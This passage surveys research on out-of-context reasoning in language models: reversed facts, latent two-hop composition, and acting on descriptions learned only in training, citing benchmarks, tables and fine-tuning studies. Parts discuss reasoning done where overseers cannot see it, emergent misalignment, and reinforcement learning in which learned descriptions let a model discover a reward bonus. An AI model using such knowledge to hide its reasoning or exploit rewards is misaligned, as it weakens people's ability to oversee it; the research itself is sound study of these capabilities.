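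The Kraken search suggests that memory mistakes are common, since the model made at least three while going through 28 people. Each description is supposed to belong to one person, but the model credited both Maxwell Alderwood and Anneliese Worley with the same mystery series, gave two archaeologists the same ancient city, and credited two people with the same restaurant chain before correcting itself. None of these mistakes was about diving, so they did no harm here. If the model had misremembered one of the earlier people as the Kraken diver, it might have stopped there.

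The researchers also gave the model more attempts, which raised its success rate. If attempts were independent and each had a 30% chance of being right, at least one of 16 would be right 99.7% of the time. Real attempts are probably not independent, because a model that tends to start with the same familiar names will keep missing the same unfamiliar ones. Luck also raises pass@16 somewhat, since picking one of the 120 names at random each time would give at least one right answer in 16 tries for about 13% of the questions.

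After ordinary fine-tuning, the model did worse than this random guesser, even though it had been trained to produce every name. The most likely reason is the behaviour that Lampinen and colleagues observed. Given a description, the model writes one of the 60 names that followed descriptions in its training data, and none of those names is a test answer.

Generating and verifying also becomes less likely to succeed as the number of candidates grows. With 10,000 names and the same 40 tries, the chance of success would be under 0.4%. Real questions usually contain clues that reduce the number of candidates. A model looking for the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer, for example, could start with famous people. But in the celebrity test the only useful clue is the description, which the model can use only after it has generated the person's name.

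Earlier results on thinking were less encouraging. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) used synthetic facts to test four ways of using knowledge, including inverse search, which means finding the person who has a given attribute. Models succeeded at inverse search about 0% of the time, however the prompt was worded. They could say whether a stored number was odd or even only if they wrote out the number first, both in training and in the test. The Gemini researchers contrast their results with the inverse search result and argue that reversal may be possible when other facts support the answer or when a model can reliably check its own guesses. The evidence for the first condition is stronger than for the second. Their model's guesses were often unreliable, and their celebrity test had only 30 people. If the true success rate were 30%, chance alone could easily move the measured rate by 8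 points either way.

The celebrity test may also have a leak, because the researchers didn't keep the test names out of the model's thinking during practice, although they had done so with the hierarchies. A model that mentioned Dominic Mullins while looking for somebody else, and then answered correctly, would have rehearsed the fact that he was a free-diver. The researchers think this made no difference, because accuracy on a single attempt was very close to accuracy on strict reversals in the second set of hierarchies, where the leak couldn't occur. That is reassuring but not conclusive, since the two tests have different candidates and questions, and the similar scores could be a coincidence. Even if there was a leak, rehearsing the forward fact would make checking easier without creating the reversed link.

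### What happened to immediate answers

Reinforcement learning without thinking did not bring the model close to the thinking model's performance on syllogisms or non-strict reversals. Reinforcement learning after augmentation also fell short on hierarchies the model had not practised on. The celebrity test compares only ordinary fine-tuning, thinking and facts in the prompt, so it doesn't measure how reinforcement learning affects immediate answers on these strict reversals.

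The size of the effect is less clear than its limit because the researchers give these scores as charts. The large gap between thinking and not thinking is obvious, but a gain of a few points from reinforcement learning alone is hard to judge. The researchers also plotted how well the models recalled facts from the training text, the control needed to tell better silent inference from better recall.

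It is also unclear whether the thinking model got better at answering immediately. Testing it after the third stage with thinking switched off would show whether the whole gain comes from the reasoning it writes before answering.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had already been through instruction tuning and reasoning training before the experiment, so these results don't show how those stages affected its ability to learn from new facts. The celebrity data allow a rough comparison with models that had no such training. GPT-3 base models answered about 0% of the reversed questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much newer model, also failed completely. Gemini's earlier training didn't lead it to store a new fact in a form it could recall in either direction. Both models scored at or near zero, though, so accuracy could miss a small improvement. The probability test that Berglund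 and colleagues used on GPT-3 is more sensitive. Someone could run it on a base model and its tuned version after teaching both the same name-first sentences, provided that both had also learned to produce the names.

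## Two-hop questions answered without written steps

After practice with thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash combined facts it had been taught into syllogisms by writing down the middle step. A model that must answer without written steps has to take that step inside the network, and it may also get the answer right by guessing or by having memorized it. A fair test has to rule out both and confirm that the model knows the two facts.

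### Building a fair test

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions about people's birth years correctly, and 80% of questions about who won a prize in a given year. If its errors on the two kinds of question are unrelated, the share of two-hop questions for which it knows both facts is

0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72

Ignoring lucky guesses, the model's expected two-hop score is then at most about 72%, even if it combines facts perfectly. This limit assumes that errors on the two facts are unrelated. It rises to 80% if the model knows the birth year whenever it knows the winner, and falls to 70% if the two errors never occur on the same question. A model that scores 36% has therefore combined the facts in about half the cases where it could have.

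In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) asked 41 models about each fact separately. They counted a two-hop question only if the model knew both facts, so that missing knowledge would not lower the score. A model's latent composability is the share of those questions it answers correctly without first writing the bridge entity.

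One of their example questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could answer correctly without retrieving 1984. Johansson was also born in the United States, so her name and the country appear together in many documents, and the United States is a sensible guess for the host of almost any event.

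The team built its test set, SOCRATES, from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It left out questions like the one about Johansson, where the answer matches the person's country of birth. It also left out questions in which the bridge can be guessed from a name, as the United States can be from "University of Washington". To find these, it asked two language models to guess the country from the name alone.

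About 100,000 questions remained. The team then searched 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections and dropped every question whose first entity and answer appear in the same document under any of their names, which left about 32,000. Questions with a year as the bridge far outnumbered the others, so the team kept only a sample of the year questions. The final set has 7,232 questions.

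The six collections stand in for the models' real training data, which is mostly private. As a check on the questions with a country as the bridge, the team also removed those whose two names appeared together on a page in Google's index. Composability fell by only about 3% in relative terms.

The search probably removes some fair questions, since two names can share a page without a model learning to link them, but leaving it out does more harm. In an earlier set of two-hop questions about celebrities, one of the six collections alone had documents containing both the first entity and the answer for 85% of the questions. When Yang and colleagues built a set with the same mix of question types but none of the safeguards, average composability was about three times as high.

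A model may still guess. The team therefore deleted the person from each question, so that it asked about the year "the person" was born, and also tried deleting the whole description of the year. If the model still gave the correct answer, the question didn't count. Nor did a correct reply that listed several candidates or mentioned the bridge entity first. Suppose a model knows both facts for 200 questions and answers 40 of the two-hop questions correctly. If it gets 12 of the 40 right without the person's name, and writes the bridge entity first in another 8, then

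latent composability = (40 − 12 − 8) / (200 − 12 − 8) = 20 / 180 = 11%

Without the corrections, it would be 20%.

### Countries and years

The two best models in the test were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Their composability depended almost entirely on the type of bridge.

| Bridge entity | Questions in the set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
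| All types | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall score is close to the score for years because 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge. If most of the questions had a country as the bridge instead, the same models would have appeared to reason reliably without written steps. The country scores are based on at most 166 questions, so their standard error is about 3 points or more, which is small compared with the gap of more than 75 points between the country and year scores.

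The question of who won the literature Nobel in Taylor Swift's birth year has a year as its bridge, and SOCRATES contains 777 other questions of the same form. A correct "Camilo José Cela" without written steps is therefore more likely to come from memory than the question's two-hop form suggests, at least in models of that generation.

With written reasoning, GPT-4o's overall composability was 92.8%. Yang and colleagues also told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step and work out the birth year first, without writing any of this down. It scored 6.1%, so the instruction didn't help.

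Part of the difficulty is in the first lookup. In Mistral 7B, a small open model, the team copied the network's internal state at the end of a phrase such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" into a separate prompt that makes the model name whatever the state represents. The model named the bridge more often when it was a country than when it was a year, so the network often seems not to have retrieved the year clearly enough to use it. The team suspects that models are exposed to combined facts about countries more often during pre-training, but it didn't test this.

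One experiment in the paper bears on what later training adds because it used OLMo 7B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, which has 557 checkpoints from pre-training alone. Its pre-training data is public, so the researchers could confirm that the first entity and the answer never appeared together in a training sequence. For 110 questions, the model knew both facts at some point. It answered 13 of these correctly at some point, 12 of them only after it had learned both facts.

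A model can therefore combine facts without written steps before any instruction tuning. However, the 12% figure overstates this ability, because a question counted as correct if the model got it right at any one of 557 checkpoints. Excluding every question that the model could guess at any checkpoint limits the inflation but can't remove it.

The 41 models also include base and instruction-tuned versions of the same open models. Yang and colleagues chart each model's score but don't compare the two versions. The scores would make a poor comparison because each covers only the questions whose facts that model knew, and because the prompts differed. Base models continued an unfinished sentence, while tuned models also received an instruction to fill in a blank without explaining. Yang and colleagues have a fairer measure that counts only questions whose facts all the compared models know,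 but they use it to compare large and small models from the same family. Larger models did slightly better, and the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini was 6.7 points.

### Chains of unrelated facts

In January 2026, a researcher tested more recent models on questions that join facts people don't normally mention together. One example is "Which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.

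Each question starts from a whole number, such as an age at death, an element's atomic number or a state's seats in the US House of Representatives. The second hop is to find something identified by that number, such as the element with that atomic number, the state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of a Nobel Prize or an Oscar in the year 1900 plus the number. A third hop might be to find that state's motto or the day of the month the winner was born.

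Unlike Yang and colleagues, the researcher didn't search training data for shared documents. For protection, the researcher relied on unusual combinations and on templates with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score under 5%. The researcher also avoided phrases that are almost names, such as "the 17th US president", which is used so often to introduce Andrew Johnson that it hardly takes a lookup.

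Models had to give only the answer. This was easy to arrange for Anthropic's models but not for Gemini 3 Pro, whose thinking can't be switched off. For Gemini, the researcher wrote the start of the reply in advance, put 20 solved examples in the prompt, limited the reply to 20 tokens and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. Some hidden reasoning could still have gone undetected, and the researcher estimated a little under a 10% chance that this greatly inflated Gemini's scores. Gemini scored near chance on four-hop questions, which would be easy with hidden reasoning, and this suggests that little or none went undetected.

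The researcher also tried adding filler after the question, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three, and every model was at or near chance on four. Gemini's score fell by a little under half from two hops to three. If it fell by the same proportion again at four hops, Gemini would score about 19%. The drop to chance suggests that the models run out of some resource, perhaps the layers needed for another lookup, although the four-hop questions also use different combinations of facts.

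Repeating the question several times helped about as much as the filler. Like the repeated "Let me think.", both give the network more positions but no more layers. In the Tesla question, the words about the element come before the words about Tesla, so the network can't begin the second lookup when it first reads them. By the time it reads them again, it may have computed the age at an earlier position and can use it in the remaining layers. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it would explain the benefit of counting only if the network can do the second lookup at the filler tokens. Brauer and colleagues found intermediate values at such tokens, which suggests that this is possible.

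Two further experiments show that the difficulty comes from doing lookups in sequence. When the researcher asked only for the sum of two stored numbers, Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, they got 7.3% and 36.0%. A model can look up the two numbers in parallel, but it needs their sum before it can look up the element.

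In the other experiment, the researcher put a table for each hop in the prompt, so that Opus 4.5 could look up every fact by matching text. With the tables and the question repeated, the model correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. The model can therefore do several lookups in sequence in a single pass, but it is much worse at this when the facts come from its weights.

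### When a newer model scores lower

Without thinking, Opus 4 answered 31% of the two-hop questions correctly, more than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released later. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the newer model's lower score. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, so by the calculation above it should know both facts for over 99% of the two-hop questions. With thinking, it got 96.8% of the whole set right, more than 65 points above its two-hop score without thinking.

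Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 at answering two-hop questions without written steps, which would be unexpected if each new round of post-training improved this ability. A developer can therefore release a better model overall without improving it, but the result doesn't show that post-training harmed it. Opus 4.5 was cheaper to use than Opus 4, which is weak evidence that it is a smaller network. A smaller network might have fewer layers for looking up the second fact, or weaker recall when it can't write out steps. The two models may also differ in pre-training data, and Anthropic hasn't said whether they come from the same base model.

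The newer model, Opus 4.5, did not do worse at every task that requires recall without written steps. It gave the correct sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death in all 128 attempts, with no help from the prompt. Opus 4 also answered reliably, but its prompt included solved examples or repeated the question.

How the models compare depends on which facts the questions use. On a subset restricted to better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%, which narrowed the gap from 29 points to one. The researcher suspects that Gemini is better at recalling award winners, which the subset leaves out. If so, part of Gemini's lead on the full set came from Opus 4 failing to recall single facts quickly, not from a weaker ability to combine them. Keeping only the questions whose facts both models know, as Yang and colleagues do, would separate the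 two explanations.

The rise from GPT-4's 9.7% to Gemini's 60% is no easier to attribute to a single cause, because developers changed model size, pre-training data and post-training over those years. Outsiders can't access the base model behind a closed system, so they can't measure how much of the ability existed before instruction tuning. They also can't search the training data for shortcuts.

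Experimenters could run this test on an open model family such as Olmo 3. They would first search its training text for documents that give the answers away, then ask the base model and the checkpoint after each later stage the same two-hop questions. They would score only the questions whose facts every checkpoint can recall. The test would need many more questions than the 110 available for OLMo 7B, because with 110 a rise in accuracy from 12% to 20% would be only about 1.6 standard errors. It would also have to suppress thinking in the reasoning checkpoints, which Ma and Hewitt's test on HotpotQA did not do.

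### Chaining facts taught by fine-tuning

Researchers who teach a model invented facts don't need to search for shortcuts. Balesni and colleagues taught invented couples and birth cities to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. All four recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They did well on new two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance when they answered immediately.

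A weak link between the facts might not show up in the answers, so the team also looked at probabilities in the two open models. Throughout training, the models gave the correct city about the same probability as a city taken from another question. Berglund and colleagues found the same for reversed facts in GPT-3. Accuracy was at chance whether or not the training data included examples of immediate two-hop answers.

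The team then tried to remove two possible obstacles inside Llama. One was the order of storage, since the marriage has to be stored in an earlier layer than the birthplace. If this were the only obstacle and facts landed in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy would be around 50%. The team forced the right order by updating only the lowest layers while teaching marriages, and only the next group while teaching birthplaces. Accuracy on the test questions stayed at chance.

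The other attempt added a training objective while the model learned the two-hop questions. This objective rewarded the model for representing the spouse at layer 10 of 32, at the last word of the description. The model learned to do this for the couples in its training questions but not for new ones, and its two-hop answers didn't improve.

Llama did answer some of the questions immediately when the two facts appeared in one training document, although the document may simply have taught it to associate the first person with the city. Accuracy fell as the team put other couples' facts between the two, and returned to chance with ten other couples. Without fine-tuning, Llama also answered some questions when the prompt contained the two facts along with those of ten irrelevant couples.

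The clearest success came from pairing a taught fact with one that Llama already knew. The team taught it, for example, that the invented Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. It then asked who created her favourite language, which requires knowing that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 such sets of facts and 63 kinds of question, the model's accuracy was

- over 99% on the taught facts
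- about 65% on the facts it already knew
- about 20% on immediate two-hop answers

If errors on the two facts are unrelated, Llama could recall both facts for about 64% of the questions (0.99 × 0.65), so it combined them in roughly 31% of the cases where it could. That estimate is too high because it includes correct guesses. Each set had only about 20 people, and the team restricted the model's replies to answers that occur in the test, so a guess would be right about one time in 20, or more often where people share an answer. Llama's 20% accuracy is still well above chance, and no shortcut from pre-training could link an invented person to Odersky.

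Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can chain two separately learned facts as long as one comes from pre-training. But they only tested chains in which the newly taught fact came first and the pre-training fact second. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can go from a fact it already knows to one it has just learned, and there is some reason to think it can't.

All four models were instruction-tuned, so the experiment has no untuned baseline for measuring the effect of that training. It does show that instruction tuning didn't enable them to combine two newly taught facts without written steps, even with hundreds of practice examples.

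### Why the second fact matters

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small transformers from scratch on facts made of abstract symbols. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some facts also appeared in two-hop questions. These are the "practised" facts in the table.

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new two-hop questions |
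|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | perfect after long training |
| not practised | practised | rises later, but only in part |
| practised | not practised | near chance |
| not practised | not practised | near chance |

A network could chain two facts only if the second had already served as a second step in training. The reason seems to be how the layers divide the work. When an eight-layer network answers a one-hop question, it has found the answer by about layer 5, and the upper layers only turn it into output. In a two-hop question, layer 5 holds the bridge entity (the answer to the first hop), so the upper layers have to look up the second fact. They have learned to do this only for facts that were used as a second step in training.

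Two experiments support this account. In the first, a linear formula predicted the network's final state from its state at layer 5 almost perfectly for single questions, as expected if the upper layers do little, but less well for two-hop questions. In the second, the researchers trained the upper layers on the unpractised facts in the form in which layer 5 would pass them on. Accuracy on the failing combinations rose substantially, although this training included no two-hop questions.

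The pattern fits the results of Balesni and colleagues. The birthplaces in their test questions had never been a second step in training, and the models failed. Facts about Scala may well have been a second step, because ordinary text often refers to something by description and then says more about it. This could also explain why countries work better than years as bridges in SOCRATES.

It also predicts that Llama, after learning an invented fact about Scala, such as the name of its mascot, would fail to answer immediately when asked for the mascot of the language that Odersky created. Balesni and colleagues propose a similar cause for the failures they observed, the mismatch between reading and writing a name that Wang and Sun proposed for reversed questions. But the small networks had eight layers and were trained on symbols, so large pre-trained models may behave differently.

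If this explanation is correct, longer post-training of the usual kind wouldn't solve the problem unless it happened to train the model to use the right facts as second steps. Zhang and colleagues' more general remedy is to make the network run the same four layers twice. It can then use a fact learned once for both lookups, and their small networks succeeded on all four combinations.

### Training aimed at silent composition

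Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, get round the same limit by letting the network take notes while it reads. They split the question into short chunks of tokens. After each chunk, a small added layer reads the network's state near the top and writes a brief note in words, or nothing if there is nothing to note. Another added component compresses the note into a set of numbers, and the network adds these to the next chunk near the bottom:

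next chunk's input = next chunk's tokens + compressed note

For a two-hop question, the note can contain the bridge entity. The network then has almost all its layers available to look up the second fact, just as if it had written the entity in its reply. The notes never enter the context window. For training, the researchers took ordinary written reasoning and had a program or a stronger model mark the earliest point in the question at which each step could be inferred.

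The researchers compared the method with four others, fine-tuning the base model Qwen2.5 1.5B separately for each method. In the "taught" test, the fine-tuning data contained the facts needed to answer the questions. In the "known" test, the researchers chose questions to match what the base model already knew. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Taught facts | Known facts |
|---|---|---|
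| Immediate answers | 33.47 | 31.92 |
| Written reasoning | 54.79 | 43.07 |
| Notes while reading (Thinking States) | 54.91 | 43.05 |
| Written steps removed gradually (iCoT) | 28.84 | 36.31 |
| Internal vectors in place of steps (Coconut) | 33.71 | 32.60 |

Thinking States scored 21 points higher than immediate answers on taught facts and 11 points higher on known ones, matching written reasoning on both. Written reasoning was about 20% slower than Thinking States, which was considerably slower than immediate answers.

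The 33% for immediate answers on taught facts is compatible with the chance-level scores that Balesni and colleagues found. The two experiments use different questions, and some of the 33% could come from guesses, facts that also appeared in the pre-training data, or second facts practised during fine-tuning. Even written reasoning reached only 43% on questions chosen to match the base model's knowledge, so recall probably still limits every method in the table.

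Whether Thinking States improves silent inference depends on what counts as silent. Neither the model's reply nor its context window contains any steps, but the network does write notes that name the bridge entity in words a person could read. Its gain therefore looks like the benefit of thinking, done where users don't normally see it. An overseer can also check the notes, which an ordinary immediate answer doesn't provide.

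iCoT and Coconut are closer to purely silent inference. iCoT starts from written reasoning and removes the steps one at a time, until the model answers immediately. It gained about 4 points on known facts but lost nearly 5 on taught ones. Coconut lets the model feed a few internal vectors back into itself before it answers, and its accuracy rose by less than a point on either test.

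## Acting on descriptions read only in training

In a test of declarative generalization, a model has to follow a description stored in its weights instead of recalling a name or a place. The best-known test comes from *Taken out of context*, in which Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including Pangolin, which speaks German. Each prompt then named a chatbot and gave an input, and the model had to write that chatbot's reply.

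### Seven invented chatbots

In its first attempt, the team fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on one sentence about each chatbot, copied 300 times. Accuracy was at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the team attributes the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task. When the team had ChatGPT reword each description 300 times, producing training lines such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%.

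The team then added descriptions of three more chatbots, one of which answers in French, with 50 sample replies from each. Accuracy on the seven test chatbots, which still had no sample replies, rose further, to about 37%. The sample replies had no effect when the descriptions were not reworded. The team leaves the reason to future work, but Jang and colleagues' result on invented capitals suggests one. Their models could use a fact in a new kind of prompt only after seeing other facts in several forms.

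The average of 37% hides large differences between the tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent after training with reworded descriptions and sample replies.

| Chatbot | Described behaviour | GPT-3 175B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | always replies "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100 | 98 |
| Raccoon | gives the opposite of an adjective | 70 | 31 |
| Aardvark | gives a country's calling code | 60 | 0 |
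| Narwhal | names the sentiment of a text | 10 | 35 |
| Kakapo | extracts a name from a text | 10 | 0 |
| Pangolin | replies in German | 0 | 0 |
| Albatross | answers incorrectly | 0 | 0 |

Quokka's reply appears word for word in its description, so the model only has to recall it. On the other six tasks, GPT-3 averaged 25%. Even the smallest GPT-3 could state what each chatbot does when asked in a new wording, so recall was not the main obstacle. But it scored only 10% at acting on the descriptions, while the next three sizes scored 14%, 29% and 37%. Part of this rise reflects general skill, because smaller models are also worse at these tasks when the description is in the prompt.

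In the two-hop version, the prompt gives only the chatbot's maker or a feature such as a 64k context window. The best model, LLaMA 13B, scored 9%. Scores on most tasks were near zero, but with one prompt the GPT-3 models replied in German to most inputs, which required combining two stored statements. In the one-hop test with a different prompt, the largest GPT-3 never replied in German, so a score of zero may reflect the prompt as much as the model.

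These results are for models from 2020 and 2023. Evans notes that GPT-3 is much weaker than recent models at multi-step reasoning, so the figures don't set an upper limit on how well current systems perform.

### A prompt in place of instruction tuning

Some failures could come from tasks that GPT-3 can't do at all. To measure this, Berglund and colleagues put the description in the prompt as an instruction to answer the question in German. Because these were base models, they placed a fixed set of examples before the instruction, showing suitable replies to other instructions. They describe this as a loose simulation of an instruction-tuned model.

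Models did better with the description in the prompt than in their weights, and the gap was larger for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 than for the 6.7-billion-parameter one. This comparison doesn't measure how instruction tuning affects the use of stored descriptions. Only the tests with the description in the prompt included solved examples, so the two conditions differ in both the examples and the location of the description. A fair comparison would have included solved examples in both.

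The team tried something similar by adding one example of a chatbot acting on its description before some of the prompts that relied on stored descriptions. The example lowered the score of the largest GPT-3, a base model, from 34% to 8% with one prompt and from 19% to 5% with another. Instruction tuning might have a different effect because it changes the weights.

### Why later training might help or hurt

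Instruction tuning trains a model on many dialogues in which replies fit an earlier description of the assistant, such as one in a system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation). If this training also leads the model to fit its replies to descriptions in its weights, the tuned model should do better on the chatbot test than its base model.

The sample replies in the experiment by Berglund and colleagues are the nearest thing to evidence for this. They gave the model a very small amount of training in acting on descriptions, and accuracy on the other chatbots roughly doubled. But those descriptions were in the training text, and the prompts for the sample replies didn't repeat them. Ordinary instruction tuning mostly puts the description in the context window, so it may teach the model to follow only descriptions it can read there.

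Later training could also make a model less likely to act on these descriptions, because it gives the model a character of its own. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes post-training as teaching a base model to play a particular character, a helpful and honest AI assistant, and looks for a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to this character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes post-training as assembling the character from fragments of many speakers in the pre-training text. A model that plays this assistant by default might not behave like Pangolin even if it knows how Pangolin behaves.

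Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) report results in *Behavioral Couplings* that at first seem to fit this concern. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on 1,000 documents about each of three invented characters, mixed with ordinary web text. One character, Acaciawl, loves owls and acacia trees. Another, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Afterwards, the models showed these behaviours in 0% or close to 0% of their ordinary answers.

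This is weak evidence that the assistant resists the description, because the questions never mentioned the characters. A model asked for its favourite tree has no reason to reply as Acaciawl. The documents also state that ordinary AI assistants have no preference for animals or trees, so a model that expresses no preference is behaving as the documents describe.

The models had nevertheless learned the descriptions in a way that could affect their behaviour. When a system prompt told Qwen3.5-9B to show one of a character's two behaviours, the other also appeared in 56% of answers for Acaciawl and 45% for Ducky. The same prompts had no such effect on the model that hadn't read the documents. The model had only read about the acacia preference, and the prompt didn't name Acaciawl or mention trees. A tuned model can therefore do something close to the two-hop chatbot test, using a behaviour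 as the clue instead of the company name. The study didn't test a base model, so it can't show whether instruction tuning made this possible.

### Descriptions followed by further training

Models that had read the documents and were then fine-tuned on 1,000 replies showing only the first behaviour also showed the second in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and the model. Without the documents, the same replies brought out only the first behaviour. In Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning on a similar behaviour instead, such as loving cats or eagles rather than owls, raised the second behaviour to at most 10% of answers.

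Hahm and colleagues also added documents about a new character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Training Qwen3.5-9B to explain science like a rubber duck then led it to recommend whisky in 64% of answers, although no document linked the rubber duck to whisky. Models fail to complete a similar chain when they answer two-hop questions about taught facts immediately. Fine-tuning may succeed here because it takes many steps rather than a single pass. It can first bring out the dislike of friendships that both characters share, which may then lead to the whisky recommendations.

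Berglund and colleagues had found a similar effect in a base model. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the chatbot descriptions and then applied reinforcement learning to its replies as Pangolin, which were short film reviews. The reward was

R = sentiment + 10 × German

where sentiment runs from 0 to 1 with how positive the reply is, and German is 1 for a reply in German and 0 otherwise. After 500 training steps, 88% of replies were in German, and the average reward reached 9.16. A control model, trained on the same text without the descriptions of Pangolin, never found the bonus for German and levelled off at 0.94.

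In the one-hop test, which used a different prompt, LLaMA 7B replied as Pangolin in German 9% of the time. At a rate like that, a model writes German often enough for the reward to reinforce it, whereas the control model, prompted in English for an English review, had almost no chance of starting to write German.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, obtained a related result with GPT-4o, a tuned model. Using 300 questions and answers per chatbot, they taught it that Pangolin replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words beginning with vowels. They then trained it in stages on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. The model came to use more of these words than a copy that had not read the descriptions.

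They also tested whether models could name a chatbot from its behaviour. GPT-4o saw up to ten replies in a chatbot's style in its prompt and had to give the chatbot's name. It identified Pangolin but neither of the others, and the smaller GPT-4o mini identified none. After seeing replies full of vowels, GPT-4o was even less likely to call itself Axolotl than before. Naming a chatbot from its behaviour is harder than acting on a description, and may be hard for the same reason as answering a reversed question.

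Descriptions therefore made later behaviour training more effective in both a base model and tuned models. The studies differ in almost everything else, so their effect sizes aren't comparable.

### The same data in base and tuned models

Few studies have fine-tuned a base model and a tuned one on the same text. The closest is *Story Imprinting* (2026), which uses stories about human characters to test which of them a model comes to resemble.

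Each set of 8,000 stories contains two kinds of helper, for example one who is polite and useful and one who is dismissive. When told not to do something, the polite helper starts talking about bees and the dismissive one about crows. The team trained the tuned model Kimi-K2.6 to write these stories on request, then held ordinary conversations with it in which the user said not to do something. The model talked about the polite helper's subject in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive helper's in about 10%. The team repeated the training with bees and crows swapped, so the difference was not due to one subject being easier to learn. With a system prompt that made the model dismissive, the preference reversed.

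The assistant character can therefore adopt new behaviour, but it adopts more from characters that resemble it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) makes the related proposal that how far a learned behaviour spreads depends on how the character elicited during training compares with the default assistant. An instruction-tuned model may then act more readily on a description of a polite assistant than on one of a rude alien. If so, the effect of instruction tuning on declarative generalization would depend on who the description is about.

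The team also fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 Base on the same stories as plain text, then used sample dialogues in the prompt to make it play either a helpful or a dismissive character. Each character mostly adopted the habit of the helpers it resembled, so the findings for the tuned model largely held. Pre-training alone seems enough for a model to attach a new habit to a kind of person.

This comparison can't show whether tuning strengthens or weakens the effect. Kimi and DeepSeek are different model families, the tuned model learned the stories as replies to a user while the base model learned them as documents, and only the base model needed sample dialogues. The stories also show the characters talking about bees and crows, so most of the experiment doesn't test descriptions alone.

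In another experiment in the same paper, stories described a helper's body language while working on spreadsheets, such as fingers pausing over the keys. The helper never voiced any dislike and gave good advice. Kimi-K2.6 then had to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task. It chose the spreadsheet 43% of the time after neutral stories, 66% after stories in which the helper seemed to like spreadsheets, and 16% after stories of dislike. The stories never showed such a choice, but their descriptions of the helper's manner changed the model's own choices. The experiment used only tuned models.

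Most recent work on narrow fine-tuning, where a model learns from data on a single theme, starts from models that have already been tuned. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), for example, uses the released Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. Readers can easily mistake such work for a study of base models because many authors call any model they start from "base". *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses "base" for GPT-4.1 and three other finished models as they were before the team's own fine-tuning.

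Starting from a tuned model also makes the results harder to interpret. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) reports training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on fewer than 100 short exchanges in which the model names a favourite team. The model's political answers then shifted, though not clearly to the left or right. Terry points out that the model may only have learned to voice opinions, which it normally denies having. A base model does not have this habit of denial, so the same exchanges might change it less even if it generalized equally well.

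The order of training could also matter. According to Hahm and colleagues, Tice and others found in 2026 that pre-training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems can shift a model's behaviour even after post-training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares training on synthetic documents with training on example dialogues, both meant to improve a model's treatment of animal welfare. After 5,000 samples of further post-training, the two models scored 52.2% and 51.7%, a difference that was no longer significant. These studies measure what remains after later training, whereas the chatbot test measures what a finished checkpoint can do with new text.

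### Reasoning models after narrow fine-tuning

Even fewer studies fine-tune a reasoning model on descriptions and test it with thinking on and off. The Gemini 2.5 Flash experiment on invented categories trained the model to think about the facts it was taught, but tested its answers to questions, not its behaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* includes Qwen3.5, which can think, but tests it only with thinking off.

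Fine-tuning can break a model's thinking, which complicates such a test. *GRADE* (2026) fine-tuned a model with a thinking mode to label the replies of AI tutors. Before fine-tuning, turning thinking on made little difference. Afterwards, turning it on lowered one score from 0.72 to 0.22, because the model left its thinking empty and wrote solutions to the mathematics problems instead of labels. Training on additional data brought the score back to 0.72. Labelling doesn't require out-of-context reasoning, but a researcher who saw only the two scores might conclude that thinking interferes with what fine-tuning taught.

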